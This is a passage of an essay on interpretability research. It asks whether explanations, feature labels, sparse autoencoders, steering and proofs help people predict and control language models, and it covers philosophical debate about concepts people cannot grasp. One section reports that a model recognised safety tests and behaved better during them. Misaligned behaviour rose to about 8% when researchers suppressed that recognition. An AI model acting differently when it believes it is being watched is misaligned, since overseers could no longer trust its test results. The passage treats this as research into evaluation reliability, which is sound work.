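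These averages include some bad explanations. With 5–15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no such benefit on a different set of tasks, where the ordinary explanations of two Qwen models didn't help any of five AI predictors. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves better, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The benefit also depends on the task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation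 Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped users predict a model's news summaries, but that there was much more room for improvement with its medical suggestions.

A model produces its chain of thought on the way to the answer, so the chain seems to offer more than an explanation written afterwards. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which of its steps depend on which. They had two models solve simple arithmetic problems, then deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. For each of 50 later sentences, 80 people with university degrees picked which of four earlier sentences would change it if deleted. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

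One of the questions suggests a less alarming reading of this result. A model calculating how far James runs in a week writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that made the difference was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not the one that gave the length of the sprint. With that sentence deleted, the model instead began a sentence about what to find first, but it may still have solved the problem the same way. The result is good evidence that readers can't tell what leads a model to write each sentence, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand its arithmetic.

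### Feature labels and circuit diagrams

Researchers have done much less to test whether the results of mechanistic interpretability help people. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) built a tool for browsing the 6,144 features of a sparse autoencoder they had trained on a model that sorts news articles by topic. Five PhD students who already knew the technique used the tool to explore the model for 30 minutes and then gave their opinions. They generally liked it, but some features made no sense to them, and others didn't respond as expected when the students typed in their own text. The researchers wanted to improve the tool, so they didn't test whether the students could predict the model's behavior better than people without the tool.

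A search of the literature found no experiment that tests whether circuit diagrams help people predict what a model will do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *ADAG* that all earlier work on tracing circuits relied on researchers' ad hoc judgement of what each feature does. Their system writes feature descriptions automatically and scores them with a language model. The researchers who draw circuits may well understand them, but there is little evidence about whether anyone else does.

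### The feeling of understanding

People's opinions of an explanation may not show whether it helped them, though asking for opinions is much easier than testing understanding. When Hase and Bansal had students rate each explanation from 1 to 7, the ratings didn't predict whether the students would get the next question right. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 percentage points. Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

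Psychologists had found something similar with everyday objects. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out step by step how the devices work, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower, because trying to explain the devices had shown people how much they didn't know. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts, procedures and stories, and strongest for things whose mechanisms people can see. This is a reason to be careful with circuit diagrams, which show parts and connections. A researcher who thinks they understand a diagram could test this by writing down, without looking at it, how the circuit produces its output.

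The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in the same year that scientists shouldn't treat the sense of understanding as a sign that an explanation is correct. He traced much of that sense to overconfidence and hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem more predictable once we know it. This objection doesn't apply to De Regt's account, which depends on what people can do with a theory, not on how they feel about it.

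Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett extended the worry to whole fields in 2024. They argued that scientists who rely on AI tools may think they understand more about the world than they do, overlook questions the tools can't address, or assume the tools are neutral. They didn't test this with an experiment, but the risk they describe applies to interpretability too, now that AI models write and grade many of the labels.

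### What a prediction test can miss

Predictions are better evidence of understanding than feelings are, but people can predict a model without understanding it. Anyone who can add and find a remainder can predict every answer of a network that has learned modular addition, without knowing that it uses waves. Some of Hong and Roth's volunteers assumed that GPT-4 would give the same answer twice, which worked well when the second question was nearly the same as the first.

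People can also understand a mechanism and still fail to predict its output. Someone who knows exactly how the clock method works couldn't calculate the scores of 113 candidate answers in their head. Some of Hase and Bansal's students also found it hard to remember what they had learned from the explanations. Colin and colleagues let participants look back at the training images so that they wouldn't have to rely on memory.

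Better questions would reduce both problems. A researcher could ask which sums a "pizza" network will be least confident about at a given frequency. Someone who understands the method could answer, without calculating any cosines, that it will be least confident when the two numbers sit almost opposite each other on the circle, while someone who only knows how to add would have no idea. A researcher could also ask how removing one of the network's frequencies will change its answers. Of the human experiments above, the one by Levy and colleagues comes closest to this because they asked about the effects of a deletion, but their participants had only the model's own words to work from.

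## Can people predict and control a model without understanding it?

People can predict many things besides a modular-addition network without knowing how they work. A thirteenth-century manuscript from the abbey of St Albans lists the time of high tide at London Bridge for each day of the moon's cycle, with each time 48 minutes later than the day before. Sailors could use a table like this about four hundred years before Newton used gravity to explain the tides.

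A tide table lets people predict the tide but not control it. Medicine has cases of control without understanding. Doctors have treated bipolar disorder with lithium since the middle of the twentieth century, and it prevents many episodes of mania, but researchers still disagree about how it works. Evolutionary theory provides understanding without much prediction or control. It explains why birds on islands so often lose the ability to fly, but nobody could have used it to predict that the dodo would evolve.

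Which ability is most useful depends on what people need. In *(Behind The Stage of) Prediction and Topological Models in Neuroscience*, Gessell imagines choosing between a model that explains why people get dementia and one that predicts that they will, and would choose the predictive one. A family planning for someone's care would probably make the same choice, but a company looking for a drug needs to know what to change.

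### Explaining as knowing what would change

The philosopher James Woodward ties explanation to control. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he argues that explaining an outcome means showing how it would have been different if someone had intervened on its causes. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because pushing the needle back up won't stop the storm. Air pressure does explain the storm, because changing the pressure would change the weather.

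An explanation in this sense lets people answer "what if things had been different?" questions, and the more of them people can answer with it, the better it is. Doctors who prescribe lithium can answer at least one, since they know what would probably happen if the patient stopped taking it, so they have a shallow explanation of why the patient is well. Someone who knew the mechanism could also predict what would happen if the patient took a second drug that acts on the same chemistry, even if nobody had combined the two before.

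On Woodward's view, people who can control something always understand a little about it, namely the connection between the cause they can change and the effect they want. The harder question is how much they gain by also knowing the steps in between.

### When better predictions come from less intelligible models

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that researchers in one part of neuroscience can now predict without understanding. They build "decoders", programs that infer a person's intended movement from the activity of neurons in the motor cortex, so that a paralysed patient can move a cursor or a robotic arm.

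An early decoder from 1986 assumes that each neuron has a favourite direction and fires most when the person wants to move that way. The decoder adds up the favourite directions, giving more weight to neurons that fire more:

movement = r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + …

Here d is a neuron's preferred direction and r is how strongly it fires. If a "down" neuron fires at strength 10 and a "left" neuron at strength 3, the model predicts that the arm will move about 17 degrees left of straight down. Anyone can see without calculating that more firing from the "left" neuron would turn the arm further left, so the model passes de Regt's test of intelligibility. Researchers used it for nearly three decades even though it rests on false assumptions, such as that the preferred directions are spread evenly.

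Newer decoders use neural networks. A network trained by Krishna Shenoy's group let users reach targets faster than the best older method did, and it was more reliable when the neurons' responses varied from day to day. But without running it, its builders can't say how the arm's movement would change if a given neuron fired more. Chirimuuta finds the same pattern in research on vision. Simple models that add up the light falling on different parts of a cell's field of view predict the cell's responses to dots and bars well but fail with films of real scenes, whereas neural networks predict the responses to both.

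She argues that the networks predict well because they can match a very complicated function, and that the same complexity keeps people from following them. Writing the function out wouldn't help much, because people can't get a feel for what an equation with that many terms will do. She expects the same trade-off whenever scientists have to predict a complex system outside the laboratory.

Scientists can use the networks to answer some of Woodward's questions by feeding in a different picture and seeing what response they predict. Chirimuuta leaves open whether this counts as an explanation in Woodward's sense, but she says the networks don't show why the neurons compute this function and not another. She also rejects a proposal by some neuroscientists to redefine understanding as the ability to predict and control, which would remove the trade-off by definition.

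### Understanding the brain through a network nobody fully understands

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner accept that complex models are harder to understand but deny that using them necessarily reduces scientists' understanding of the brain. Neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and the model is only a means to that.

In their example, an outcome depends on five factors. Bob's model just adds the first two, and he can use it perfectly. Alice's model adds all five with the correct weights, but she remembers only four of the weights (0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2) and sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes. For illustration, suppose the forgotten weight is 0.1 and every factor equals 10. The true outcome is 27. Alice gets 26 if she makes no mistakes, and Bob gets 20. If the third factor then doubles, the outcome rises to 34 and Alice's answer to 33, while Bob's stays at 20. Alice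 understands her model less well than Bob understands his, but she knows more about how the system behaves and what would change it.

The example works because Alice has a short list of factors with a number beside each. A trained network doesn't come with such a list. Crook and Kästner recognise this and distinguish two obstacles. The researcher doesn't start with the explanation, and it may not be simple once found. They think later analysis can often overcome the first obstacle, and that a person can learn a lot from an explanation that isn't simple. They agree that whether this works for a particular network is an empirical question.

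One of their real cases avoids the problem. Researchers studying working memory trained some networks whose connection strengths could change briefly during a task and others whose connection strengths couldn't. Both kinds could hold items in memory despite distractions, but the networks with changeable connections coped better when some connections were lost, and their activity looked more like that of the primate prefrontal cortex. The researchers learned what difference the mechanism makes by comparing networks with and without it, so they didn't have to decipher the weights.

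Interpretability researchers, by contrast, want to understand the network itself. They can still learn from partial accounts, as Alice does. But Chirimuuta's trade-off then applies to their explanations, because an account simple enough to grasp will usually predict the network's behavior less accurately than running the network would.

### Changing a fact in the wrong place

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether people need some understanding of a network to change it precisely. They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights.

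They first used a method called causal tracing to find where the model stores a fact. In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" and gives that word a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the model's representation of the words "The Space Needle" cuts the probability to 0.001. The researchers then put back the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time, and see how much of the probability returns:

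tracing effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p original − p noised)

A layer with an effect near 1 carries almost all the information needed for the answer, so it seems a natural place to edit the fact. Hase and colleagues used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one chosen layer so that the model outputs a false statement, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden.

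Across 652 facts, the tracing effect barely predicted where an edit would succeed. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, whose success varied more, and with other tasks, such as erasing a fact. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

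They suggest that information builds up gradually from layer to layer, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows where information about a fact is present, but not where it is easiest to change the model's output. Tracing did benefit the research behind ROME more broadly, because it helped show which word position matters most. The experiments cover only short English prompts and two fairly small models. Still, for these facts, people could change the model's output even when they were wrong about where it had stored the information.

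### Asking the model works better than adjusting it

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making a model bring up a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it answers an unrelated request. They used two of Google's Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts in each of four settings. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

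score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

Marks of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5, but any zero makes the overall score zero, so a method can't do well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignore the question.

The researchers also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text. The detection score below is the chance that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

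| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Prompting gave the most control, and it requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Gemma had been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison was bound to favour prompting, but that doesn't matter to people who only want a certain kind of answer. Retraining the model on examples also easily beat the sparse autoencoders. LoRA, a common retraining method that takes little compute, scored 0.615.

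The probe's results show that a direction in a model's activations can be a reliable sign of a concept without being a good way to control it. The probe was nearly the best at recognising when a concept was present, but pushing the activations in the same direction had little useful effect. Choosing autoencoder features that were better for detection didn't improve steering either.

The weak autoencoder scores partly reflect bad labels. The features came with automatically written descriptions, which Wu and colleagues say often focused on particular words and missed more abstract ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and rarely on others. Steering with these features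 scored nearly as well as LoRA but still worse than prompting.

This is some evidence that knowing better what a feature represents gives people better control over it. The gain isn't all due to the labels, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, and the tags were simpler than many of the original concepts. Prompting also improved on these tags. The particular concept someone needs to steer towards may not be among those that work. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

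### Weak results for sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes, which need much less compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave less priority to research on sparse autoencoders.

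In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried sparse autoencoders on other tasks, including finding misleading patterns in a dataset. The autoencoders looked promising, but simpler methods gave similar results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers write that they were "initially tricked" several times by apparent gains that disappeared once they found a strong alternative to compare with.

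The autoencoders may not have provided much understanding, so it is too early to conclude that understanding is no use for these tasks. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. If autoencoders do about as badly on real models, researchers who used them were working from a list of features with most of the entries missing or wrong.

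### Making a model stop noticing that it is being tested

Steering can be useful where a prompt isn't. Some language models detect when they are in a safety test, and may behave better because of it. Telling the model that the situation is real doesn't solve this, because a tester would say the same thing.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, describes a way round the problem. Researchers found directions in the model's activations connected with recognising a test, suppressed them, and ran the tests again. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

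The researchers only partly understood the model. They knew roughly what the directions stood for and could observe the effects of suppressing them, but they couldn't fully explain how the model gets from "this is a test" to a decision. Their partial understanding was enough to show that the score of 0% wasn't reliable evidence on its own.

This did not settle why the behaviour got worse. The model may have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. But the same directions could also carry something else, such as general suspicion or caution, and suppressing that would make the model less careful in real use too. Pushing the activations in random directions would show whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect, but to distinguish test recognition from caution, the researchers would have to know more about what the later layers do with the information.

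### What testing can't reach

A model that recognises tests is an extreme case of a general problem. Suppose a model passes 10,000 randomly chosen tests without a single failure. By a standard rule in statistics, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / number of tests passed

(This uses the usual 95% confidence level.) If people use the model a million times a day, that would allow 300 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the tests. If it doesn't, even a billion successful tests are weak evidence of how reliable the model will be.

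Knowledge of a mechanism can apply to new situations in a way that a record of past successes can't. The Breakout network, for instance, will ignore the bricks however they are arranged. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* compares predictive AI with epicycles, the circles upon circles that astronomers used for a thousand years to forecast the planets' positions without explaining them. It also mentions a transformer that learned to predict simulated orbits without finding the laws behind them. Newton's laws apply to both Mars and a newly discovered comet, but epicycles fitted to Mars can't predict the comet's path.

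The benefit depends on identifying the right mechanism. Tests would usually reveal a mistaken account of a model's ordinary behaviour, but a mistaken account of how it would behave in a situation that can't be tested may go unnoticed.

### Shorter proofs from better understanding

Jason Gross and colleagues found a way to measure how much an explanation adds. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), they tried to prove mathematically that a small transformer is accurate at picking the largest of a few numbers.

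With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are

64 × 64 × 64 × 64 = 16,777,216

possible inputs. The simplest proof is to run the network on all of them and count the right answers. This takes no understanding, and it is hopeless for a language model, which has far more possible inputs than any computer could go through.

Gross and colleagues also worked out how the network does the task. Its attention goes mostly to the largest number, and the rest of the network copies whatever number gets the attention. A proof can therefore check that the largest number always gets enough attention to outweigh the others, which requires looking at only a few numbers at a time. Checking three at a time involves at most 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 combinations, one sixty-fourth as many as running every set of four.

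"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested 102 strategies for proving a minimum accuracy on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism. They also tended to guarantee a lower accuracy, because a proof that skips details has to assume the worst about them. A more faithful account of the mechanism brought the guarantee closer to the network's real accuracy. An explanation that merely sounds convincing wouldn't do this, so the method tests faithfulness without relying on anyone's opinion.

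The main obstacle was small errors without any pattern. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 effects, each of which could change a score by up to 0.01. A proof has to cover the case where they all point the same way and add up to 1. If the effects are unrelated, they will mostly cancel out, and the total will typically be around 0.1. A large network has far more of these effects, and a proof based on the worst case may guarantee nothing.

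### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wants to replace proofs with estimates that assume leftover effects cancel unless someone finds a reason they don't. It aims to calculate from the weights how often a network will do something, at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would in the same amount of computing time.

A single neuron shows why this could help with rare events. Suppose it adds up 100 unrelated inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and fires if the total is at least 50. The total will usually be within about 10 of zero, and the chance of reaching 50 is about 3 in 10 million. Anyone can calculate that chance from the description of the neuron. Someone who tested the neuron on random inputs instead would need more than three million tries, on average, to see it fire once.

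The estimate can also be wrong if it misses how the inputs are related. If something earlier in the network drives all 100 inputs to +1 together once in every thousand cases, the neuron fires thousands of times more often than calculated. An accurate estimate depends on knowing about such relationships, and understanding the rest of the network can provide that knowledge.

In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested ways to estimate how often small transformers produce rare outputs, ones that occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. Some methods modelled the network's activations and extrapolated to rare cases. Others searched for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrected the estimate for having searched. Both kinds did better than random testing. The search methods did best, and they need very little understanding of the network, but they can fail if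 the inputs that cause the behaviour are too hard to find.

Even tiny networks are difficult to understand well enough to make good estimates. In January 2026, the centre released AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 weights each. The largest network that the centre's researchers felt they more or less fully understood had 32 weights. They had also worked hard on a 432-weight network that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list, but they didn't fully understand it.

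### Which tasks need an understanding of the mechanism?

People can predict and control a model without understanding how it works when they can check the result and try again. A company that wants a chatbot to answer politely can write a prompt, read a sample of the answers and change the prompt. The same approach works for correcting a fact, or for predicting how a model will do next month on requests like this month's.

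Some tasks only require knowing what one part of the model does. People can use a probe to flag harmful requests if they have measured how often it is wrong, and they can use steering to reveal that a test result was misleading. They should expect both methods to be less reliable outside the conditions they tested. A probe that works on English prompts may fail on coded ones, and someone who understood what it was detecting could better predict when it would fail.

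Predicting and controlling a model without understanding its mechanism becomes hard when the important cases can't be tested. A developer may want to know what a model would do if it controlled a power grid, or whether it would misbehave once in a billion conversations. Good results on ordinary tests are weak evidence about either. Searching for failures helps, but not finding any doesn't rule them out.

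People could avoid such situations, for example by keeping the model away from power grids or having another system check each of its actions. They would then have to predict less about the model, but anyone relying on it would still need to know that the checks will work in the cases they couldn't rehearse.

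## Could a model use concepts that people cannot grasp?

Researchers who study a model's mechanism to predict what it will do in situations nobody can test are assuming that people could understand the mechanism once someone found it. People can clearly understand the Breakout network's mechanism, because everyone already knows what a ball's direction and landing place are. A model that does its task better than any person may rely on distinctions that nobody has drawn before. People could probably learn many of these, but perhaps not all.

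### The part that translation can't reach

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out the problem with two sets. Let M be the concepts a machine uses and H the concepts a person already understands. Then M − H contains the machine's concepts that the person lacks. With some effort, or a good explanation, the person can learn some of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the rest alien concepts:

A = the concepts in M − H that no effort or explanation can bring into H

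For someone who has just learned the rules of chess, a fork (one piece attacking two others at once) belongs to M − H, but a teacher can move it into H with two or three examples. A machine may therefore have many concepts that people lack and still not be much harder to understand, and the obstacle is serious only if A contains something that the model depends on.

Interpretability researchers have to hope that models don't use concepts people cannot grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this hope as a conjecture, the *principle of explanatory optimism*. The strong form is that people can understand everything that matters for the behaviour of a system that has learned to explain some part of the world. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. In either case, people may need plenty of time, memory aids and concise explanations. Both forms cover only systems "within some explanatory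 complexity class", and Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it to others to define such classes.

They say openly that they argue only for the principle's importance, not its truth. If most of a model's important concepts were alien, mechanistic interpretability couldn't succeed, and its researchers should consider doing something else. People might also end up living in a world built on knowledge that no person has. If the principle is true, people can eventually learn whatever machines discover. These are good reasons to find out whether the principle is true, but they aren't evidence that it is.

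The principle resembles the idea that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. A person with enough paper could likewise carry out any network's calculation, but as with the digit network, this wouldn't be enough to understand the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the length of a usable explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights. This condition still allows explanations that are too long for a person to read. If length grew with the square root of the number of weights, an explanation of a model with a trillion weights would take about a million characters, the length of a long novel. If it grew with the number of weights to the power of 0.9, which also meets the condition, the explanation would take about 63 billion characters. The weak form has a similar gap, because a chess program might follow human principles in 95 positions out of 100 and win because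 of the other five.

The principle could be true in two ways. Machines might learn the same concepts as people once they are good enough at their tasks, or they might still have concepts of their own that people can learn. Some philosophers have doubted that untranslatable concepts could exist at all.

### Davidson and the untranslatable language

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson attacked the idea that different peoples, or scientists before and after a scientific revolution, could think in ways that nobody can translate into one another. He asked how anyone would recognise such a way of thinking. To treat a creature's noises as speech, an interpreter has to work out what some of them mean, together with what the creature believes and wants. If the interpreter can't work out what any of the noises mean, that is as good a reason to conclude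 that the creature isn't speaking as to conclude that its speech is untranslatable.

He also asked what it would mean for sentences in such a language to be true. He thought our grasp of truth depends on statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where "snow is white" translates the German sentence. Without a translation, we cannot complete the statement.

At most, this rules out a machine whose concepts are *all* alien. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's problem arises even if only a few of a machine's concepts are alien.

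Davidson also discussed partial failure. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but differ in where the smaller one stands. The friend may have misjudged the boat or may use "yawl" differently. Davidson held that an interpreter must assume that most of a speaker's beliefs are true, and can make sense of a disagreement only against that background. He concluded that there is no sharp line between having different concepts and different opinions.

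This makes it harder to say exactly where translation has failed, but it can still fail. An interpreter who shares thousands of words with a speaker may have no equivalent for another of the speaker's words. Networks trained on human tasks usually have the shared background with people that Davidson thought necessary. A chess program and its opponent use the same board, rules and definition of winning, even if the program rates one position above another for reasons the opponent can't identify.

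Davidson's interpreter has only speech and behaviour to go on, but researchers can also change a network's activations. Tests like Harding's may show that a pattern represents something before anyone can say what it represents, so researchers can have evidence of a concept without having a translation of it.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining a world in which nobody develops beyond the mental age of nine. These people could talk to one another and learn a good deal about their surroundings, but they could never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. Some truths would therefore be permanently beyond them, and a follower of Davidson among them who called that idea meaningless would be wrong. Nagel thought adult humans might be in the same position in relation to some other kind of mind.

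Nagel's example makes a strong case that a whole species can be unable to understand some truths, and it illustrates how that species could reasonably suspect this without being able to state any of them. It doesn't show that any existing machine has grasped such a truth. Nagel stipulated the children's limit, but nobody knows where the limit for adults lies. Adults can write things down, invent notation and divide a problem among thousands of people over several generations. But these aids may not be enough, just as a notebook wouldn't enable a child to understand general relativity.

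### Contents that people happen to lack

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that AI systems could have kinds of content, or meaning, that people don't have. In one of their examples, lifespans in a community are falling and nobody knows why. People give an AI system medical records, weather data, crime reports, traffic records and other data. It identifies a crucial factor and points to a few hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system as instances of it. The factor might be a known disease, or it might fit none of our categories, in which case people would struggle even to say what sort of thing it was.

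In a second example, an AI system that makes maps is free to redesign its methods. It gradually mixes spatial, temporal and political relations until people no longer recognise the results as maps. They then know even less about what the system is doing than in the first example, where they at least know that it is sorting things into a category.

Cappelen and Dever give two reasons why Davidson's method of interpretation might fail for AI systems. People might see that a system sorts things intelligently but find that none of their own categories sorts them the same way. The method also depends on the speaker's beliefs and desires, and an AI system may have none. Davidson could also use the second reason, replying that a system without beliefs has no concepts to translate.

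Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because that is what the position of its quartz crystals means "for rocks". To rule out such claims, they ask what contents are for. Among other things, contents help explain what someone does and whether it was reasonable. The rock's crystals don't do this, but if states inside an AI system play a similar enough role, we can count them as contents even if nobody can translate them.

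They also describe two ways to cope without a translation. In *bridging*, people find a content of their own that corresponds to the machine's without being the same. For example, "I am in pain" doesn't mean the same as "ouch", because it reports the pain instead of expressing it, but it works well enough for most purposes. In *integration*, people acquire the machine's content, perhaps by introducing the word "gloobish" for whatever the system detects when its red light flashes. Cappelen and Dever warn that introducing a word achieves very little by itself, since someone could use it without any idea what the light responds to.

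Cappelen and Dever's examples make a good case that M − H could contain strange concepts, but not that any of these are alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. Cappelen and Dever themselves suggest that people might learn the lifespan category by looking at enough instances.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility results

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims to show that people will be unable to understand some decisions of advanced AI systems. He uses "unexplainability" to mean that no explanation of a decision can be both "100% accurate" and comprehensible. He accepts that explanations of simple systems with narrow tasks, such as playing noughts and crosses, can be both.

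In his main argument, he treats an explanation as a compressed copy of the model and its data that loses no relevant information. Some data can't be compressed this way. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can give each of the eight a shorter code of its own. Among longer strings of a given length, no method can shorten as many as one in 500 by ten or more digits.

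The counting argument is mathematically correct, but it concerns arbitrary strings. Networks that do well on new examples have learned regularities, and regularities make compression possible. The Breakout network's method, for example, fits in one sentence. An explanation can also leave out whatever made no difference to the decision. The counting argument therefore gives no reason to think that a large model lacks a short description, though it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

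To illustrate the problem, Yampolskiy describes a system that considers a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. Listing them all with their weights would help nobody, and naming only the top two could mislead in the same way as LIME's short list of flu symptoms. But an explanation between these extremes, such as "the applicant's debts are too large for their income", might accurately summarise thirty of the facts.

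A second argument is that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it can't fully understand a mind with many more. This would follow if understanding a system required a separate mental state for each of the system's states. But people who know how to add understand addition, although nobody could hold all of its infinitely many sums in mind.

Yampolskiy also appeals to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He argues that if decisions correspond to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, then some decisions have no explanation, though he concedes that this correspondence need not preserve what the decisions are about. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the record of a network's calculation on an input is a formal proof that the network produces its output for that input. Each of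 the network's decisions therefore has a proof, however unhelpful. Gödel's theorem might still matter for general claims about what a program will do on infinitely many inputs.

The remaining argument is a comparison like Nagel's: adults give children simplified or false explanations of some things, and a far more intelligent machine might have to do the same for us. Yampolskiy predicts that people won't be able to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because no one has ever scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against each other and don't measure how difficult an idea is. An AI system could avoid the problem by making only decisions it can explain, but Yampolskiy objects that these wouldn't always be the best ones. The same objection applies to models built around human concepts.

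### Do networks come to represent the world in the same way?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. One reason they gave was that the more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations of the world will work for all of them. If they are right, and if people's concepts reflect the same reality, the set of concepts that models have and people lack might shrink as models get better.

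They tested this on pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the *k* other pictures that an image model represents most similarly. They did the same for its caption in a language model and counted how many of the neighbours matched:

agreement = number of shared neighbours / k

Here *k* was 10, so two shared neighbours give an agreement of 0.2. Better language models agreed more with image models. The highest average agreement was about 0.16, well above the 0.01 expected by chance with about a thousand pictures but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score reflects weak agreement or strong agreement hidden by noise.

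Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity between networks give higher scores to larger networks simply because they are larger. To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that each item in one network was paired with a random item in the other. Any similarity left after shuffling couldn't come from the networks representing the same items in similar ways. After the correction, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. Different networks still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between those items did not match.

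For example, suppose one model places a wolf, a dog, a car and a bus on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11, and another places them at 0, 4, 10 and 15. In both, the wolf and the dog are nearest neighbours, and so are the car and the bus. But the dog is nine times as far from the car as from the wolf in the first model, and only one and a half times as far in the second.

Researchers haven't settled how much to conclude from the correction. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that kept their trend differ from those that lost it in what they compare, as well as in whether they measure local or overall structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that, as language models grow, one corrected measure of overall structure still trends in the same direction if researchers prepare the data as Huh and colleagues did. It concludes that overall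 convergence "remains open".

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that image and language models agree less about an item's nearest neighbours as the collection of items grows, while two models of the same kind continue to agree much better. This would be expected if image and language models share broad categories but not fine detail. Among a thousand varied pictures, almost any sensible model will put a dog near other dogs. Among millions, an image model might group it with dogs in the same pose, and a language model with dogs in similar stories.

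None of these comparisons includes people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a possible test. If better models approach a true picture of reality and brains share that picture, then whatever makes models more alike should also make them more like brains. Even a good match would be only indirect evidence about concepts, because similar patterns of activity don't guarantee that a person could state or use what a model has learned. The comparisons also mostly cover everyday pictures and text, whereas concepts that people cannot grasp seem most likely in areas where machines do better than people.

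### Human ideas in chess programs

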